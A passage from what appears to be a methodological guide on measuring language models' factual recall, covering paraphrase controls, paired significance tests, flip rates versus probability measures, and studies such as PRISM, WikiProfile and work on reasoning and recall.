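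*Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a slightly more conservative form, which subtracts one from the difference before squaring and here gives 10.9. When few questions change, it is better to calculate the exact probability, as for a series of coin tosses. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 problems, in which a new method fixes eight failures and causes one new failure. The basic formula gives p ≈ 0.02, and the exact calculation about 0.04.

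Both accuracy scores come from the same questions, so the answers can be compared question by question. In the example, this gives the four-point fall a standard error of 1.2 points and a 95% interval of 1.7 to 6.3 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired comparison because it gives a more precise result without extra questions. A common mistake is to treat the scores as if they came from different sets of questions, which in the example gives a standard error of 1.9 points.

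Flip rate has no such built-in test, because even an unchanged model sometimes flips. Kübler and colleagues compared two compressed versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the original on 25,282 questions. One version's answers changed between right and wrong on 8.7% of the questions, with no loss of accuracy. The other's changed on 9.0%, and its accuracy fell by 0.8 points, far too large a drop to be chance. The two versions would have looked almost equally damaged if judged by flip rate alone.

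### Subtracting the paraphrase control

McNemar's test shows that accuracy fell after the index change. To determine whether the index change caused the fall, the tester also needs a paraphrase control that leaves the options in their original order.

If the paraphrase makes 80 right answers wrong and 55 wrong answers right, accuracy falls by 2.5 points, to 77.5%. That leaves only 1.5 of the original four points attributable to the index change.

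Those 1.5 points need their own paired test, which compares the answers after the index change with the answers after the paraphrase. The result depends on how often the two edits affect the same questions:

| Questions on which both edits change correctness | Right only after the paraphrase | Right only after the index change | McNemar's statistic | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 145 | 130 | 0.8 | 0.37 |
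| 95 (60 losses and 35 gains) | 50 | 35 | 2.6 | 0.10 |
| 130, the most possible | 15 | 0 | 15.0 | 0.0001 |

The difference is 15 questions in every row, but the evidence ranges from negligible to very strong. If a tester publishes only the totals for each edit, readers cannot tell which row applies.

If the middle row is the true one, the 95% interval for the remaining effect runs from −0.3 to 3.3 points, so the index change may have had no effect beyond that of the paraphrase. The model gets 69% of the questions right in all three versions.

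The tester can also check whether the index change disturbed more answers than the paraphrase, counting changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Correctness changed on 140 questions after the index change and on 135 after the paraphrase. Of these, 95 changed in both cases, 45 only after the index change, and 40 only after the paraphrase. This is no evidence of a difference (p ≈ 0.59).

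Keeping only the questions that the model first got right removes all the gains, so the model seems to lose 11.3% of its right answers after the index change and 10% after the paraphrase. Lucky guesses probably account for part of both losses. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, found a similar pattern between two versions of Llama. Among questions that the old version got right at least 80% of the time, the new version did reliably worse on 105 and reliably better on none. Part of that is regression toward the mean, since questions with scores near the top have little room to improve. A control drawn from the same filtered questions is subject to the same effects, so the tester can subtract them.

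The paraphrase control also produced a fall of 2.5 points, which is larger than chance would usually produce (p ≈ 0.03). The reworded questions may be harder, or some may have changed meaning. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) offers a way to check. It collected 30 answers to each original prompt and each edited one, on questions about statistics, and compared the numbers of correct answers. Across 26 models, the differences centred near zero. That rules out a consistent effect in one direction, though individual edits could still help or hurt.

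### Why every edit needs a control

*Compared to What?*, published in May 2026, gives the fullest argument for the paraphrase control. It starts from the fact that nobody can change an idea in a prompt without changing words, so every edit also makes incidental changes. Replacing "male" with "female" in a patient's description, for example, introduces a token that may be rarer or fit less well with the words around it. The tester could instead have changed the pronouns or added a sentence stating the patient's sex, and each choice might affect the answer differently. Moving Warsaw from A to C has the same problem, since it also changes which city comes first and which one is closest to the answer.

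The paper's main example uses 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender should not matter. Swapping the gender made an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model change its answer on 14.9% of them. Rewording one sentence changed the answer on 14.1%, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.27). Without this control, the 14.9% would have looked like evidence of gender bias.

A 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the only model the abstract mentions, changed its answer on 7.4% of questions after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase. The difference is small but statistically significant (p = 0.04), so the effect doesn't always disappear when compared with the control.

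A paraphrase that rewrites half the prompt is a poor control for a one-word change. When the researchers increased the share of reworded tokens from 5% to 60%, Llama-3.1-8B's flip rate on one question rose from 6% to 14%. So they had GPT-5.2 write each paraphrase to change about the same share of tokens as the edit under test, with up to 50 attempts to get within half a percentage point of that share.

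An earlier study, MedPerturb, reported that models were sensitive to a patient's gender and style of writing. The reanalysis repeated it with 100 patient descriptions and three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient could manage at home. The four edits were swapping the gender, removing it, adding uncertain language and adding colourful language. With two Llama 3.1 models and five measures, this made 120 tests against the paraphrase control.

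Only five tests were significant, all for colourful language on the smaller model. Neither gender edit had a significant effect on any question. But with 100 descriptions, a small effect could easily go unnoticed, so the result doesn't show that gender had no effect.

The match was also poor for the heaviest edits. The uncertain and colourful versions typically changed more than half the tokens. Of the 196 edits that changed over 20%, only 43 got a closely matched paraphrase, and the other paraphrases all changed too few tokens. A control that is too mild makes an effect easier to find, which strengthens the negative results but weakens the five positive ones. The researchers doubt that the mild control explains those five, because half of the paraphrases for colourful edits reached at least 97% of the target share of changed tokens.

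The researchers also used a different control, which only added a sentence about a family member coming to the appointment. This changed far fewer tokens than the style edits did. Against this control, many more of the style effects looked significant, but the gender edits still had no significant effect.

A control this strict might hide real effects, so the researchers also tested it on occupation data, where they expected to find one. They gave Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B 4,472 short biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography from male to female made "professor" less likely in both models, by much more than the paraphrase did. The effect on the answers themselves was tiny. For Qwen3-32B, the gender swap flipped 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase.

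As a sanity check, the researchers then tested two edits whose effects were obvious in advance. After swapping the patient's gender, they asked, "Is this patient male?" The two Llama models changed their answers 87% and 96% of the time, far more than after a paraphrase. Making the patient a year older, which should not affect the answer, had almost no effect. One of the five measures barely reached significance on the smaller model (p = 0.046), but running five tests at the 5% level will produce a false alarm fairly often.

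Someone testing recall can use the same two checks. Replacing Poland with Hungary should change nearly every answer the model knows, while adding a full stop should change almost none.

The same paper also reworked an older study of racial bias in pain treatment and found that in four of the five cases where groups differed significantly, paraphrasing also had a significant effect. This is a weaker argument than the direct comparisons above, because two effects can both be significant even when one is much larger, as with the index change and the paraphrase in the 1,000-question example.

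### Why probabilities reveal more than flips

A flip rate registers a shift only when the model's top answer changes, and most of the professor-or-nurse answers were far from changing. The gender swap moved the models' log-odds (the logarithm of one answer's probability divided by the other's) by about 0.5, while the log-odds varied across biographies with a standard deviation of 15 to 20. A shift of 0.5 would take a model from 50% to 38% on an evenly balanced biography, but it would leave the top answer unchanged on nearly all the others.

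On a separate, smaller set of 1,724 biographies, Qwen3-8B's excess flips were no longer significant (p = 0.09), but the difference in JSD was still significant (p ≈ 0.00002).

*Compared to What?* reports the same result from simulations, which added random shifts of known size to real model outputs and counted how often each measure detected them. JSD and KL divergence detected moderate shifts reliably, while flip rate detected them little more often than it gave false alarms. Part of that advantage comes from the data rather than the formula, because the simulation calculated JSD from exact probabilities but flip rate from randomly drawn answers.

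JSD can barely register a large change in odds when a probability is near 100%. If the probability of "Warsaw" falls from 99.9999% to 99.999%, its odds fall tenfold, but the JSD is almost zero. The change in log-odds shows both the size and direction of this shift. However, the shift has little practical effect, because the model will still answer "Warsaw" almost every time.

Many commercial models don't provide their probabilities. A tester can estimate them by asking each question several times and calculating how often the model gives each answer.

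### Variation from one run to the next

Always taking the most probable token reduces the random variation in a model's answers but doesn't remove it. When Kübler and colleagues reran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with this setting, correctness changed on 1.3% of questions. Changing the hardware or software changed it on 2.4% to 2.8%. This happens because computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding them in a different order can change the rounding. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this kind of variation mattered most for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly at all near 0 or 1. Answers about facts that a model holds weakly are therefore the most likely to flip because of rounding alone.

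Cacioli tested how misleading a single run can be by putting 2,000 questions to two versions of Llama, ten times each. Single runs flagged 329 questions as changed, but the repeated runs showed no reliable change for 83 of them (25%). Single runs also missed 179 of the 425 questions (42%) that the repeated runs flagged. Cacioli writes in the abstract that single runs "falsely flagged 25% of unchanged items", but the 83 questions are 25% of the flagged questions and about 5% of the unchanged ones.

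The 42% is probably too high. Cacioli counted a difference of two correct answers in ten as reliable for every question. If a model has an even chance of being right, two sets of ten answers will differ by at least that much about half the time, even when nothing has changed. Shuffling the version labels produced as many as 229 apparent improvements, compared with 321 under the true labels.

Averaging several runs makes a test more sensitive. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, asking each question twice removes a third of the variance in the score, and asking four times removes half. No number of repeats can remove more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. For a coding test with 164 problems, Wang (2025) estimates in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that comparing two models' overall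 scores can detect a difference of about 11 points. Comparing the scores problem by problem reduces that to 8, and averaging repeated runs as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Switching off random sampling is no substitute for averaging repeated answers. In Miller's example, it turns a question with a 60% chance of success into a certain success and one with a 40% chance into a certain failure. The score varies as much as it would with one random answer per question, and repeating the questions no longer reduces that variation.

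Repeating the original prompt can also serve as a control, but a weaker one than a paraphrase. In the MedPerturb reanalysis, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model shifted the answers more than repetition did. Only two of the 14 also shifted them more than the paraphrase control did. The two tests used different statistics, so the change of control may not explain the whole drop from 14 to two.

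### Questions that share a fact

McNemar's test assumes that results on different questions are independent, but a model that can no longer recall Poland's capital may fail all four questions about it.

Suppose the 1,000 questions cover only 250 facts, with four questions each, and the changes in correctness within a fact have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the result is then 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.5 = 2.5 times as large. McNemar's statistic falls from 11.4 to about 4.6, and p rises from 0.0007 to 0.03. The correction can be larger on real tests. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the usual one.

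The simplest remedy is a bootstrap that draws whole facts. The tester picks 250 facts at random from the list, allowing repeats, and keeps all the questions and versions for each fact together. The tester then recalculates the difference between the index change and the paraphrase, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives the interval. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, did this with 30 questions in six wordings each, counting them as 30 independent units rather than 180. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, handles both paired and grouped data.

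### Running many tests

A tester who tries five kinds of change on four models runs 20 tests. If none of the changes has an effect and the tests are independent, there is still a 64% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 20 tests needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less. Holm's method, which Hanna and Feng used, is less strict but gives the same protection against false positives. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

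How many tests to correct for is partly a matter of judgement. *Compared to What?* grouped its tests by measure and model and corrected for the 12 in each group, which set the threshold at about 0.004. Correcting for all 120 at once would have lowered the threshold to 0.0004, and the significant result for flip rate (p = 0.001) would not have passed. But the five measures all describe the same answers, so correcting for 120 independent tests would have been too harsh. Choosing one main measure in advance avoids the problem.

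A single test across all tasks can miss an effect that occurs in only one of them. One of Kübler and colleagues' compressed models showed no significant fall in performance across all tasks together (p = 0.21), but its performance on the worst-affected task fell by more than chance would explain (p = 0.01, after correcting for having picked the worst task). A recall test that covers capitals, authors and founders should therefore report results for each relation as well as the total.

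### When almost every answer is right

A model that scores 99% on 1,000 questions has only ten wrong answers that could become right. If it also assigns high probability to its correct answers, few of those will change either, which leaves the test with little data. If only five answers change, even five losses and no gains give p = 0.06. The smallest result that reaches the 5% level is six changes, all in the same direction.

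When a test result is not significant, the report should therefore state how large an effect the test could have detected. In the 1,000-question example, where the index change and the paraphrase lead to different outcomes on 85 questions, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 2.6 points. Having the same chance of detecting a 1.5-point difference would take about 3,000 questions.

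Adding questions so easy that the model gets them right in every version, or so obscure that it always gets them wrong, won't help measure the shift. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ten times on 12,032 questions and found that it got nearly half of them either right every time or wrong every time. Removing such questions reduces the computation a test needs with little loss of sensitivity, but accuracy on the remaining questions no longer represents accuracy on the full set.

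### What a report must state

1. **The models and settings.** Give the exact version, the date of the test, the sampling settings, whether the model reasoned before answering, and how many times it answered each prompt.
2. **The sample.** Give the number of facts as well as the number of questions, and say whether the test kept only questions that the model first got right.
3. **The counts.** For every change and every control, give all four numbers: right both times, right then wrong, wrong then right, and wrong both times.
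4. **The definition of a flip.** Say which changes count and what the total is. In the example, the choice moves the rate from 9% to 17%.
5. **The control.** Show sample paraphrases, say how much of the prompt they changed compared with the edit under test, and say who or what checked their meaning.
6. **The paired difference.** Compare the edit with the control question by question, and give an interval. For the index change, this is 1.5 points, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 3.3.
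7. **The number of tests.** Include the ones that found nothing, and name the main measure and the correction.
8. **The smallest effect the test could have detected.** Without it, readers can't tell a steady model from a test that was too small.
9. **The individual answers.** With the prompts, outputs and grades for each question, other researchers can work out the overlaps and try a different measure.

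## Telling recall from pattern-matching

Even when a change to the prompt shifts a model's answers more than a paraphrase does, the tester still has to work out why. A model may answer that the Swedish author Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden because it learned where she was born, because her name sounds Swedish, or by luck. If it answers "Denmark" after the change, it may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it but be unable to retrieve it from the new question. Something in the prompt may have overridden what it learned, or it may have misinterpreted the task.

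### Which test separates which explanations

For a right answer, there are three pairs of explanations to separate:

| Explanations | Test | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Recall or shortcut | Ask about people whose names suggest the wrong country | Recall gives the true country, and the shortcut gives the one the name suggests |
| Recall or guess | Reword the question and repeat each wording | A recalled answer mostly stays the same, and a guess varies |
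| Shortcut or guess | Ask about invented people with Swedish-sounding names | The shortcut keeps giving "Sweden", and a guess varies |

Bruce Willis is a good subject for testing whether a model recalls a birthplace or guesses it from the name, because he was born in West Germany but his name suggests an English-speaking country. For Astrid Lindgren, the tester can ask for the town of birth instead of the country, since "Vimmerby" is hard to infer from her name.

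For a wrong answer after a change, there are six pairs:

| Explanations | Test | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Never stored or not reached | Give the text that normally leads up to the fact, or let the model reason first | Only a stored fact should come back more often than guessing allows |
| Never stored or overridden | Remove the misleading material | An overridden fact comes back |
| Never stored or misread | Ask about a very famous subject under the same instructions | A model that misreads the task fails here too |
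| Not reached or overridden | Remove the misleading material but keep the new wording | An overridden fact comes back, and an unreached one doesn't |
| Not reached or misread | Explain the task more plainly, without hints about the fact | Only the misreading clears up |
| Overridden or misread | Replace the misleading material with neutral text | An overridden fact comes back, and the misreading remains |

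The misleading material could be a false statement or a set of solved examples with false answers. Researchers can conclude only by elimination that a model never stored a fact, because a model that fails under every wording tried might still succeed under another wording or with a different name for the subject.

### Sorting the right answers

*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, released in 2024 and published in 2025, uses the Lindgren example to criticise earlier research on how models recall facts. That research collected right answers and treated all of them as recall. The paper's own method, PRISM, applies three criteria:

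1. **Fact completion.** The prompt leaves a fact unfinished, and the model continues with something of the right type, such as a place after "was born in".
2. **Confidence.** The answer is among the model's three most probable continuations for at least five rewordings.
3. **No shortcut.** The answer doesn't rest on a surface cue, and the subject is well known enough for the model to have memorised the fact.

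These criteria define four scenarios. A continuation that isn't a fact, such as the next word of a story, is generic language modelling. A factual answer given without confidence is guesswork, and a confident answer that relies on a cue is a shortcut. A confident, correct answer with no sign of a cue counts as exact recall.

PRISM checks for three kinds of cue. The first is overlap between the subject and the answer, as when Llama 2 7B continued "Limanaga, the capital city of" with "Lim". The second is a prompt that suggests the answer even without the subject, which PRISM detects by replacing the subject with "He" or "It". The third is a name that suggests the answer. To detect this, PRISM prompts the model with "Astrid Lindgren is a common name in the following country:" and checks whether "Sweden" is among the ten most probable words.

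PRISM's name check can flag real recall as a shortcut, because a model that remembers Lindgren as a Swedish author may also put "Sweden" high on that list. The check can also miss shortcuts. GPT-2 XL answered that Thomas Ong is a citizen of Singapore, and PRISM accepted this as recall, although Ong is a common surname there.

The researchers asked GPT-2 XL about invented subjects to get clear cases of shortcuts. The model still gave confident answers about many of them. For example, it gave Japan as Hirashima Hideyoshi's country of citizenship and linked Nina Schopenhauer with philosophy.

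**The 1,209 right answers.** The researchers then examined CounterFact, a dataset that earlier studies had used to locate facts inside models. GPT-2 XL had answered 1,209 of its items correctly. The checks flagged 510 of these as possible shortcuts, and 365 concerned subjects with so few Wikipedia page views in 2019 that the model had probably not memorised them:

| | Possible shortcut | No shortcut found |
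|---|---|---|
| Obscure subject | 172 | 193 |
| Better-known subject | 338 | 478 |

The table leaves out 28 items, apparently because they had no page-view figure. Only 478 items (40%) look like recall, and some of those may be lucky guesses. CounterFact has only one wording per fact, so there is no way to check confidence.

The 40% is a rough estimate. The checks show only that a shortcut was available, and a model could still have recalled the fact without using it. Page views measure how many people looked up a subject, which may differ from how often the fact appeared in the training data.

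If the scenarios are real, the models should process them differently internally. The researchers tested this with causal tracing. They added noise to the subject to make the answer less probable, then restored the original internal state at one token and layer at a time and measured how much of the lost probability came back.

For exact recall, restoring the middle layers at the subject's last token had the largest effect. For guesses and ordinary text, restoring late layers at the end of the prompt had more effect. No single place stood out for shortcuts. When the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject to the end of the prompt in GPT-2 XL, the answer's probability fell by up to 80% for recall, 40% for guesses and 7% for ordinary text.

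A mixture of recall, shortcuts and guesses produced much the same pattern as recall alone, even though only a third of the mixture was recall. A study that averages over all right answers can therefore describe a process that produced only a minority of them.

A small classifier trained on the tracing results identified the scenario in 72% to 78% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. But it may have been detecting unfamiliar names rather than distinguishing recall from shortcuts, because the recall cases all concerned well-known subjects and the shortcut cases all concerned invented ones. Testing it on shortcut cases about famous people would help settle this.

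The models were GPT-2 XL from 2019 and two Llama 2 models from 2023, and all prompts were in English with the subject mentioned early. PRISM has to be rebuilt for each model, because models differ in which facts they recall and which cues affect their predictions.

### Shortcuts in comparison questions

A model can use a shortcut even when it has the relevant knowledge, whereas PRISM treats a shortcut as a substitute for missing knowledge. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten open models which of two rivers was longer, which of two cities had more people, and similar questions about ten kinds of subject. They also asked for each number separately, such as the length of each river. The models would have been right more often if they had compared the numbers they gave.

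Three cues influenced the choice: which name came first in the question, which subject was more popular, and which was more closely associated with words like "longest". These cues are often right, since long rivers tend to be famous. The researchers therefore built a balanced set of questions in which each cue pointed to the right answer half the time, independently of the other cues and of the model's own numbers. They measured each cue's influence with a risk ratio:

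RR = P(right answer | cue favours it) / P(right answer | cue favours the other option)

A ratio of 1 means the cue has no influence. For order, the ratio was calculated in whichever direction put it above 1, because some models pick the first name more often and others the second. Order had the largest effect of the three cues in every model, and its ratio was almost 2 in Qwen3-1.7B. The ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity and 1.05 to 1.15 for association. The ratio for the model's own numbers reached about 1.5 in the largest models, but order had a larger effect than those numbers in most of the smaller ones.

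For the smallest models, a simple statistical formula using only the three cues predicted their choices better than their own numbers did. Models with 32 billion parameters made choices that matched their own numbers more often, especially when those numbers were accurate and far apart. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave more accurate numbers than some much larger models but did worse on the comparisons.

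Some of the gap between numbers and comparisons may come from how the researchers counted answers. They asked for each number in three ways and kept the answer the model was most confident in, but they counted all 12 versions of every comparison.

Reasoning before answering raised the Qwen3 models' accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points but did not make their answers consistent with their own numbers. In many of the traces the researchers read, the model seemed to choose an answer first and then produce numbers to fit it.

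A tester can use the same design on a small scale by asking a model for the lengths of the Danube and the Rhine, then asking twice which river is longer, naming a different river first each time. If the model gives the right lengths but its choice depends on the order, it can recall the facts and isn't using them to compare the rivers.

### Facts a model has stored but can't recall

Calderon and colleagues studied wrong answers about stored facts with WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia that they released in February 2026. Each fact has ten questions. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the band Love and Money:

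| Number of questions | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| 2 | Read the article up to Paterson's name, then complete the sentence or answer a question about it |
| 2 | Name the bassist, without the article (direct questions) |
| 2 | Name the band, without the article (reverse questions) |
| 4 | Answer the direct and reverse questions with four options |

They put these to 13 models from Google and OpenAI, with and without reasoning, and collected eight answers per question, about 4.5 million in all. A question's grade g(q) is the number of correct answers divided by the number of correct and incorrect ones, leaving out answers too vague to grade. They then defined two terms:

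- A model has **encoded** a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two questions that include the article.
- A model **knows** a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for all four questions that have neither the article nor options.

They tested encoding only without reasoning, so that the model couldn't work the answer out. Combining the two definitions gives five profiles. The table leaves out facts that a model knew with reasoning but had not encoded, which were at most 1% for these models:

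| Model | Not encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with reasoning | Encoded but not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, both since superseded, had encoded 98% and 95% of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall 26% and 34% of all the facts despite having encoded them. (The paper's introduction gives 25% to 33%.) When models built for reasoning used it, they recalled 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that they couldn't recall directly. In an August 2026 summary, Calderon and colleagues therefore describe recall, rather than storage, as the bottleneck for leading models.

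Of the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 83% and both reverse questions correctly for 74%. When it could choose from answer options, it did better on the reverse questions, at 91% against 86% for the direct ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the model has linked the two names in both directions but has trouble producing one of them.

The answer options may cause this comparison to overstate what a model recalls. The reverse question about Love and Money mentions Friends Again and also includes "Friends Again" as a wrong option, which a model can rule out without knowing anything about either band.

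WikiProfile found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 statistical tests. These tests compared overall success rates, which can stay equal while individual answers flip, so the result does not necessarily contradict the evidence that rewording causes flips.

### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

A model needs one success out of two to encode a fact and four out of four to know it. Suppose it has a 90% chance of passing each of the six questions, independently, so that none is harder than any other. The expected results are:

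encoded = 1 − 0.1² = 99%

known = 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

That is a gap of 33 points, close to GPT-5's actual gap, without any special difficulty in recall. The assumption of independence is unrealistic, because a model that fails one question about a fact is more likely to fail another. If the six questions always passed or failed together, the gap would disappear.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of the true gap between encoding and recall. Counting only the direct questions, GPT-5 fails to recall 17% of the facts it has encoded, or about 16% of all facts. This is roughly half the original 34%. Gemini 3 Pro's gap also halves, from 26% to about 13%.

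Even then, a model has to pass both direct phrasings, and GPT-5 fails at least one of them on 17% of its encoded facts. Each phrasing misses 17% if both fail on the same facts, and they miss 8.5% on average if they fail on entirely different ones. An ordinary direct question would therefore miss between 8.5% and 17% of the facts GPT-5 can produce when given the article, which is much less than the headline figure.

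The same arithmetic weakens Calderon and colleagues' inference that rare facts are mostly encoded but hard to recall. GPT-5 had encoded 98% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of articles and 91% of those from the least-viewed fifth, and it directly recalled 78% and 53% of those encoded facts, respectively. Suppose that every question about a rare fact is harder, with an 85% chance of success instead of 95%. Encoding would fall from 99.8% to 97.8%, and knowledge from 81% to 52%. An equal rise in difficulty across all the questions would therefore produce a small gap in encoding and a large one in recall.

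The study also doesn't settle whether every fact it classifies as encoded is really in the model. The article's opening gives clues that the question alone doesn't, and a strong model may use them to guess well. Calderon and colleagues had a language model choose answers that were hard to guess, and Gemma 3 1B's low score suggests that the articles don't simply give the answers away. A stronger control would use articles about events after the model's training ended, since any success on those would measure guessing.

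The researchers tried thresholds other than 0.5, but this doesn't address the problem because the rule still requires one success for encoding and four for knowledge. Publishing the success rate for each of the six questions would let readers compare encoding and knowledge on the same basis.

### What reasoning adds

Comparing the same questions with and without reasoning avoids the mismatch, because both sides face the same rule. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, did this in March 2026 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all run with reasoning on or off. They drew up to 100 answers to each question and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If c of n answers are right, the estimate for one question is

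pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets of factual questions. On one set, it nearly doubled the figure for Qwen3-32B at some values of k.

A high pass@100 can come from guessing. A model with a 2% chance of guessing the answer on each try has an 87% chance of getting it at least once in 100 tries. The researchers reduced this risk in one of their two question sets by choosing relations with many possible answers. Reasoning also raised the accuracy of single answers, and repeated guessing can't explain that gain.

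Most of the questions asked for one simple fact, so they required little reasoning. To find out why reasoning still helped, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on single answers rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with the repeated sentence on one question set, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the extra length mattered. On the first set, the benefit increased with length up to about 2,000 tokens and then shrank.

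This is some of the best evidence that models store facts they can't recall directly. The repeated sentence contains no information about the question, so the additional right answers must have come from what the model had learned. Some of those answers could still be better guesses, because extra computation might also help a model use a shortcut.

Real reasoning helped more than the filler. The researchers extracted the facts the model mentioned while reasoning and removed any statement that gave the answer away. Giving the model this short list, with reasoning turned off, recovered most of the improvement in pass@k. Recalling related facts seems to make the answer easier to reach. But reasoning that contained invented facts led to wrong answers more often.

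Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found similar gains on trivia questions. Reasoning raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 45.2% to 60.1% and Olmo-3-7B-Think's from 41.4% to 55.1%, but raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score only from 11.8% to 12.7%. To switch reasoning off, they forced the model to leave its reasoning empty. This is an unusual condition for models trained to reason, so it may account for part of the difference.

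They then trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason about trivia, rewarding only right answers. Its score rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on new trivia questions and from 30.7% to 34.9% on a set of questions from Google searches. The training questions probably supplied few of the facts needed for the Google questions, so most of that gain likely came from better access to facts the model already knew. On SimpleQA, whose questions are much harder, the score rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, which chance could explain.

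It helps to run every changed prompt in a perturbation test both with and without reasoning. If a model gets a simple factual question right only with reasoning, it has probably stored the fact. This inference fails when the model can work the answer out from other facts, as it often can with a date or a comparison.

### Consistency across neighbouring facts

A model that answers a question correctly every time it is asked may still not know the answer firmly. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-30B on 995 questions that it had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When the prompt showed several other AI systems all giving the same wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%.

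The model may simply have deferred to the majority, so the fall doesn't mean that it lacked the facts. Xu and colleagues asked whether anything could predict which answers would survive. They wrote about eight questions on related facts for each of 2,000 facts and combined the results into a score:

S = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Here p is the share of right answers to the main question, and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for its m neighbours. If a model always names Warsaw as Poland's capital and is right 90%, 80% and 50% of the time on three neighbours, its score is about 0.71. If it always gets even one neighbour wrong, its score is zero.

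They ranked the facts that each model answered with perfect consistency and compared the top and bottom 35%. These are the falls in accuracy after wrong answers from other systems or related distractions appeared in the prompt:

| Model | High neighbour score | Low neighbour score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 17.6% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 11.3% | 22.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 18.7% | 28.3% |

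One model always gave Belfast as the city in Waldo County, Maine, where a certain railway began. But it answered "No" when asked directly whether Belfast was in Waldo County, and when the prompt placed another town in the county instead, it gave that town as the answer.

Another model also rated the high-scoring facts as easier and more popular, with a median popularity of about 7 out of 10, compared with 4 for the low-scoring facts. Neighbour consistency may therefore mostly measure how well known a subject is. Finding out whether it measures anything more would require comparing equally popular facts. Many of the neighbour questions also have yes-or-no answers, which a model can guess correctly half the time. Testers who use this method should balance the "yes" and "no" answers and include false neighbours, such as a question about whether Warsaw lies on the Danube.

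### Two readings of a sensitive answer

Researchers can read a flip as a sign that the model had only matched the prompt to the answer superficially. If it had stored the fact, a harmless change of wording shouldn't change its answer. The comparison study supports this reading for small models, whose choices follow the order of the names more than the numbers the models themselves give. PRISM also supports it, since GPT-2 XL answered confidently about people who don't exist. WikiProfile's evidence of encoding doesn't refute it, because a model that had only memorised the article as a string of words would also complete the sentence.

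Others see sensitivity as normal for any memory that works through cues. Calderon and colleagues compare models' failures to the tip-of-the-tongue experience, in which a person can't produce a name but remembers it when something related comes up. On this view, a change of wording removes a useful cue but leaves the fact stored. The gains from filler and from related facts would be hard to explain if the fact weren't stored. However, this view can excuse any failure, because a tester can always suppose that the fact is stored and the right cue hasn't been found. A claim of storage therefore needs at least one success that guessing and shortcuts can't explain.

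The two readings make different predictions:

| Change | Superficial matching | Memory reached through cues |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a real subject with an invented one that has a similar name | The answers stay much the same | Accuracy on the real subjects is well above what the name alone would give |
| Ask about a subject whose name misleads | The misleading answer appears in nearly every wording | The true answer appears in some wordings |
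| Add a related fact that doesn't point to the answer | The true answer becomes no more likely | The true answer becomes more likely |
| Teach a new wording using some of the stored facts | Only those facts become available in that wording | Other stored facts become available too |

Heinzerling and Inui's experiment already provides good evidence on the last prediction. With a few hundred examples of a new wording, RoBERTa could recall most of the other birthplaces it had memorised. This favours a memory reached through cues, though the model was small and had learned all the facts from one sentence pattern.

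The related-fact experiment by Gekhman and colleagues suggests the same thing, but its facts came from the model's own reasoning about the question, and some may have narrowed down the answer without stating it. A cleaner test would use people whose names suggest the wrong answer. Bruce Willis, for example, was born in Germany. Adding the sentence "Bruce Willis played John McClane in *Die Hard*" should, if anything, make the model more likely to give "the United States" as his birthplace. If it made "Germany" more likely, that would be hard to explain by superficial matching. The test would also need a control that adds the same sentence about other American actors, to check that it doesn't make "Germany" more likely for them too.

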